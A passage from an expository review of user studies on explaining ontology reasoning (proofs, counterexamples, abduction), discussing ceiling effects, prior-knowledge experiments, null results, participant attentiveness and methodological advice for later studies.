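The differences were not significant (p = 0.731). This time the test was too easy (a ceiling effect). Students without an explanation already got 88% of the answers right, so even a perfect explanation would have added fewer than three points. The researchers had also calculated that they needed 158 students.

In Study VI, members of the group interviewed 18 regular users of the ontology editor Protégé, who had to repair ontologies so that a missing conclusion would follow. In one task, the reasoner did not classify a pizza with jalapeño peppers as spicy. Sixteen of the 18 users preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no explanation. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, and six preferred counterexamples.

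The students in Study V had rated counterexamples slightly higher. The different tasks may explain this, because abduction suggests statements that a person repairing an ontology could add, while the students only had to judge what followed. The interviews give good reason to offer both tools, but they don't show that people repair ontologies better with the tool they prefer.

### Whether prior knowledge reduces the need for detail

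*Evonne* (2022) describes the group's web tool for viewing proofs, in which users can hide parts of a tree. As in EVEE, they can also shorten the proof by listing the terms they already know, since a doctor, for example, doesn't need a proof that the esophagus is part of the digestive system.

Study VII examined the idea behind this feature. Borgwardt and colleagues invented two subjects, magical artefacts and science fiction, so that nobody would know about them beforehand. Each of the 95 participants read one proof about each subject. Before one of the proofs, they watched a short video explaining the background to about half of the steps, which was meant to make them "experts" on that subject.

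Both proofs started collapsed, showing only the conclusion. One conclusion was that the Sunfang Brooch, a Thaelari relic, is a forbidden etheric relic. Participants clicked to open the steps they needed and then filled five gaps in a summary of the proof, choosing from three options for each. The researchers expected people who had seen the video to click less, find the task easier and finish sooner. None of the three differences was significant.

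The study tested whether people who know a subject open fewer steps of a proof. This is only indirect evidence about how they would do with a proof tailored to them, because no participant saw a proof with the familiar parts removed.

#### What the interviews revealed

In Study VIII, seven people with some knowledge of logic did the same tasks and then talked about them. Their answers cast doubt on most of the measurements.

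They reported that participants could pass the comprehension test without looking at the proof, by choosing the options that fitted the sentences. The pass mark was three right answers out of five, and someone guessing at random would have passed one such test about 21% of the time. The test was meant to exclude people who had not read the proof, but it could not do so reliably. It was also easy for the participants in Study VII, 80 of whom made no mistakes.

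The number of clicks did not measure how much detail people needed. The seven participants were asked to open steps only when necessary, but also to answer questions about the proof, and they resolved this conflict in different ways. Some opened everything because they weren't sure they could rely on the video. Across Studies VII and VIII, 39 of the 102 participants opened the complete proof even on the subject they had supposedly learned.

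Completion time was not a much better measure, because people got faster with practice. Of the 102 participants, 77 finished their second task sooner than their first, while 46 were faster on the task with the video. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, so practice did not favour either one, but it added a lot of variation that could hide a small effect.

The difficulty ratings had a different weakness, because participants rated the comprehension questions, while the hypothesis was about the difficulty of the proof. The seven interviewees tended to rate the questions "slightly easy" after the video and "slightly difficult" without it. This difference is in the expected direction and suggests that knowledge may help people who are used to logic and take the task seriously, but seven people are far too few to confirm this.

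### How much the null results can support

A non-significant result can mean that two formats work equally well or that the study could not detect the difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to tell these cases apart. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Then they test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction, usually by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits.

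None of the eight studies reports such a test, but the published figures allow a rough one. In Study V, the interval for the benefit of counterexamples over no explanation runs from about −0.9 to 1.6 points. If a gain of one point out of 24 is worth having, the study cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit. Even a narrower interval would need caution, because floor and ceiling effects can bias equivalence tests too. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) reports simulations in which they did so, sometimes while making the wrong conclusion look more certain.

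Study VII does better here, because its sample was large enough to rule out a big effect of this video on clicks, time and ratings. Judging from the published test results, the average effect was probably no more than about 0.3 standard deviations on any of these measures. The study's weak points are the measures themselves and the video, which may not have made anyone feel like an expert. Someone who has worked with an ontology for years might still need much less detail.

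#### Participants who may not have been reading

Studies II, III, IV and VII recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research. Everyone who finished a study got the same amount, which gave people a reason to hurry. Several people completed the larger studies in under 15 minutes and still passed the attention checks, such as "In this statement, please choose 'No'." In Study III, a person could fail two of the four checks and stay in the analysis. If many participants hardly read the proofs, the format of the proofs cannot have made much difference to their scores.

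Recruiting from another website would probably not solve this. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compared four sources of online participants, and those from Prolific were the most attentive. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied readers for the studies of ship warnings and table queries, were less attentive.

Alrabbaa and colleagues suggested in 2022 that open questions might reduce the problem, since people cannot answer them by ticking a box. Language models have since made open questions less likely to help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of them may not have used a language model, but researchers can no longer assume that a fluent answer shows what the participant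 understood.

#### The missing comparison

None of the eight studies compared a full proof with the bare premises. For the cell cultures, that would mean giving one group the five axioms and another the axioms with the proof, then asking both which axiom is to blame. In Study I, Borgwardt and colleagues left out bare premises because they had chosen examples that needed more explanation. In 2022, Alrabbaa and colleagues listed this comparison as future work and expected it to show a larger effect than the choice between text and trees.

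Whether a proof helps people more than the premises alone is also the more important question, because if it doesn't, the format of the proof hardly matters and programs could skip building and wording the intermediate steps. The expert comparison of ProofTeller's messages came closest to addressing this, but a language model received the premises or the proof, and the experts judged only what it wrote.

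### Advice for later studies

Borgwardt and colleagues end their 2026 paper with recommendations based on all eight studies. They advise researchers to try out the tasks on a few people from the same population first, which would probably have exposed the floor effect in Study III and the ceiling effect in Study V. They also recommend mixing easy and hard tasks, repeating each condition several times, checking that a manipulation such as the video has worked, and asking participants open questions about what they were thinking.

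Other choices involve a trade-off:

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised sessions | researchers notice misunderstandings at once | they take a lot of time |
| Participants who know logic | better data, less training | there are few of them |
| Everyday subjects | familiar words | people use what they already know |
| Invented subjects | no prior knowledge interferes | coherent examples are hard to invent |
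| Letters or nonsense words | the logical structure is clear | they put off people who don't know logic |
| Multiple-choice questions | a program can score them | people can guess |
| Logical symbols | short and unambiguous | laypeople need training |
| Natural text | laypeople can read it | longer and less precise |

They recommend supervised sessions and participants who know logic. Both would improve the data, but people who know logic are not the ones who most need explanations in English. In 2020, the group said its ultimate goal was to explain conclusions to subject experts who are not familiar with logic. Supervised sessions with doctors or biologists who use a real ontology would be slower and more expensive, but they would test the explanations on their intended readers.

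Borgwardt and colleagues recommend natural text for studies with laypeople, but warn that translating formulas into text sacrifices precision. For example, in description logic, "every cell culture contains only cells" is true even if a culture contains nothing, which is why the first axiom about cell cultures also states that every culture contains a cell. Few English speakers would separate the two statements, so they may conclude from "contains only cells" that a culture contains a cell. A study would count this as a mistake in reasoning, even though the reader understood the English sentence in the usual way.
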